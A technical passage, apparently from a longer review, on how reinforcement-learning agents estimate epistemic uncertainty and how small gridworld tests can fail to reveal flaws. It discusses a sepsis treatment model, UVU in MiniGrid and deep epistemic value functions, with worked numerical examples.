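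A test within the tabular model can't show whether the states themselves are adequate. Suppose one state combines two equally common kinds of patient, one with a 90% chance of survival and the other with 50%. As data accumulate, the agent becomes certain that the chance is 70%, which is wrong for every patient. Its epistemic uncertainty falls to zero and its aleatoric variance settles at 0.21. Of this, 0.04 comes from the difference between the two kinds of patient, which a better description of the state would reveal. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the real state space is continuous and the dynamics more complex. According to *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, sepsis researchers have generally used continuous states in recent years, for which no finite table exists.

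### When data about one state change the estimate for another

With continuous measurements, an agent may never visit exactly the same state twice, so it needs a function, such as a neural network, that generalizes from the states it has visited. Visit counts then no longer measure how much the agent has learned about a state.

In the simplest case, an agent assumes that value changes linearly along a row of five cells. Suppose it has 100 noisy returns from each end but none from the middle. Its estimate for the middle cell is the average of its estimates for the two ends, so its standard error there is about 30% smaller than at either end, and it is most certain about a cell it has never visited. This certainty is justified if the values lie on a line, but badly wrong if there is a cliff in the middle. The estimates are also no longer independent, because the middle cell's has a correlation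 of 0.71 with each end's.

Luis and colleagues ran into another problem when they moved their uncertainty Bellman equation from grids to networks. The local uncertainty in their theory measures how much the average value differs between the next states that the learned models predict, and it was often only about 0.001. If one network values every nearby state at 0 and another values them all at 10, the average is 5 everywhere and the local uncertainty is zero, even though the two networks differ by 10 on every one of those states.

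The looser estimate used instead, based on the networks' full disagreement, did best overall on six simulated control tasks and beat the alternatives on four of them. A different estimate had done best in the grids, so the grid results are not evidence about the size of the values this one gives.

### Choosing which doors to open

Some tests lie between a small table and a real problem. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) proposed a substitute for an ensemble, UVU, that needs less computation. A network with fixed random weights assigns an arbitrary value to every state and action. The program uses these values to calculate made-up rewards, each equal to the present value minus γ times the next one. A second network learns values from these rewards using the recorded moves. It recovers the arbitrary values if the data cover everything the policy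 would do later. The squared difference between the two networks' outputs is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose that γ is 0.7 and the fixed network assigns 2 to the first state and 1 to the second, which is also the last. The made-up reward for the first move is 2 − 0.7 × 1, or 1.3. If there are no data from the second state, the learner's value there stays at its random starting point, say 4. Its value for the first state is then 1.3 + 0.7 × 4, or 4.1. The gap between the learner's value and the fixed network's is 3 in the second state and 2.1 in the first, so missing data about a later state also produces a gap in earlier ones.

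Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the squared gap equals, on average, the variance across an ensemble of value networks. The proof doesn't connect this variance to the posterior spread, so UVU should be overconfident wherever an ensemble is.

They tested the method in MiniGrid, a collection of gridworld tasks. The agent earns 1 point each time it opens the door of a named colour, and is then moved to a random place. The recorded data came from an agent that behaved expertly when the right door was in the south or west wall and followed a random network when it was in the north or east wall. At the start of each episode, the new agent could reject four of six colours and then had to attempt one of the other two. Ideally, it would keep the colours for which the data showed how to succeed. The table gives the average return for three maximum grid sizes.

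| How the agent chose colours to reject | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| local novelty | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| novelty including later states | 10.41 | 7.40 | 5.64 |
| ensemble of 3 networks | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

Random network distillation measured local novelty, which is how unfamiliar the present state is, regardless of what comes later. It did worse than rejecting colours at random. The data contained most combinations of task and grid, including those where the recorded behaviour was poor, so the novelty of the starting state was a poor predictor of whether the agent could finish the task.

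UVU did about as well as 35 networks. Increasing the number of networks from 15 to 35 added only 0.08 points in the smallest grids but 0.44 in the largest, so a researcher who tested only the smallest grids might have decided that 15 networks were enough.

The returns depend only on how an agent ranks the six colours, not on the size of its estimates. To check the size, Zanger and colleagues could have calculated the true values for a sample of layouts and compared the estimates with the networks' actual errors. This is feasible because the layout stays fixed during an episode. If the largest grid has an eight-by-eight interior and one door in each wall, each layout has only 256 combinations of position and direction, out of about 377 million across all layouts.

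### How deep networks lose epistemic uncertainty

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* looks for the stage at which uncertainty estimates go wrong. Each value function it studies is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random function. Training cancels the random function where there are data, and the remainder elsewhere is the epistemic uncertainty.

The usual choice of random function is another neural network. On a one-dimensional test problem, these networks were nearly straight lines, so cancelling one at a few points cancelled it almost everywhere, and the uncertainty disappeared in the gaps between the data. The researchers replaced them with wavy functions, whose values at distant points are almost unrelated. They compared three methods on eight standard regression datasets, leaving out the middle third of the range of one input. The first score is the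 probability that a badly predicted point from the gap gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar point.

| Method | Detecting unfamiliar points | Correlation with the error |
|---|---|---|
| wavy random functions | 0.844 | 0.18 |
| ordinary random networks | 0.749 | 0.18 |
| plain ensemble | 0.734 | 0.30 |

The wavy functions were best at detecting unfamiliar points, but the plain ensemble's uncertainty followed the size of the errors more closely. If a researcher reported only one of these scores, the choice of score would determine which method looked better.

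Temporal-difference learning adds a second fault. The random function enters the training target as a false reward, equal to γ times its next value minus its present one. If γ is 0.9, the present value is 3 and the next value is −2, a move that earns nothing is treated as if its reward were −4.8. UVU uses the same false reward with the opposite sign, but it does no harm there because a separate network learns from it. The remedy here is similar, with one network for the real rewards and others for the uncertainty. On a simulated running task, this improved the estimates only when the random functions varied slowly enough. That task has no table from which to solve for exact values, so each reference value had to be an average of 16 rollouts, which has a standard error of a quarter of the returns' standard deviation.

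The third fault appears when the agent acts on its estimates. Exploring a place removes the uncertainty that made it attractive, so what the agent seeks keeps changing, and a network can gradually lose its ability to adapt. In a U-shaped maze, more and more of the policy network's units became inactive and exploration stalled. Partly resetting the networks at regular intervals prevented this.

DeepSea, a standard grid test, did little to distinguish good random functions from bad ones. On a 50-by-50 grid, the complete new method only matched the strongest older one, but it covered more states than all the older methods in a spiral maze and the running task. Random network distillation improved exploration on DeepSea but failed in the maze. The researchers point out that the network received each DeepSea cell as a separate input, which makes almost any random function a useful novelty signal.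 An experimenter can make a grid test more demanding by giving the network each cell's coordinates instead, so that it has to generalize between cells.

### How much a failure or a pass should count

Failing a small grid test is stronger evidence about a method than passing one. Suppose a researcher thinks a method is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A sound method would pass the test 95% of the time, but an unsound one would still pass 60% of the time because the grid doesn't trigger its faults. A pass then raises the probability that the method is sound from 50% to only 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%.

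The failure is weaker evidence if the test may have been unfair. If mistakes in the code or a mismatch with the method's assumptions made sound methods fail 25% of the time, the probability after a failure would be 38%. Wavy random functions, for example, depend on distances between inputs, but in a grid with a separate input for each cell, all cells are equally far apart. A poor result there would not show that they fail where distance is informative. A wrong answer from Luis and colleagues' exact equation in a grid with loops is evidence against using it in such grids, but not against their proof.

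Valdettaro and Faisal found that the adapted ensemble lost its uncertainty even with little data. This is more worrying for the sepsis program, because its networks also trained in a model built from recorded data. Festor and colleagues used a different version of the method, and their networks may not have converged as fully, so the result may not carry over exactly. But having 752 states would not make the networks account for errors in the estimated table. Defenders of the method should have to show that its uncertainty estimates stay high when patient data are scarce and training is long, and the published sepsis table makes that test possible.

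If an ensemble matches the posterior spread in a ten-cell grid, its code is probably correct and it can represent ignorance about a transition table. It may still fail when cells share inputs, when the state omits something that affects the outcome, or when its prior gives the true dynamics very little probability. An experimenter can add these difficulties to the grid one at a time by using coordinates to describe cells, hiding whether a gust is coming, or drawing the wind from a distribution that the agent's prior makes unlikely. The experimenter can still calculate the right answer in each case.
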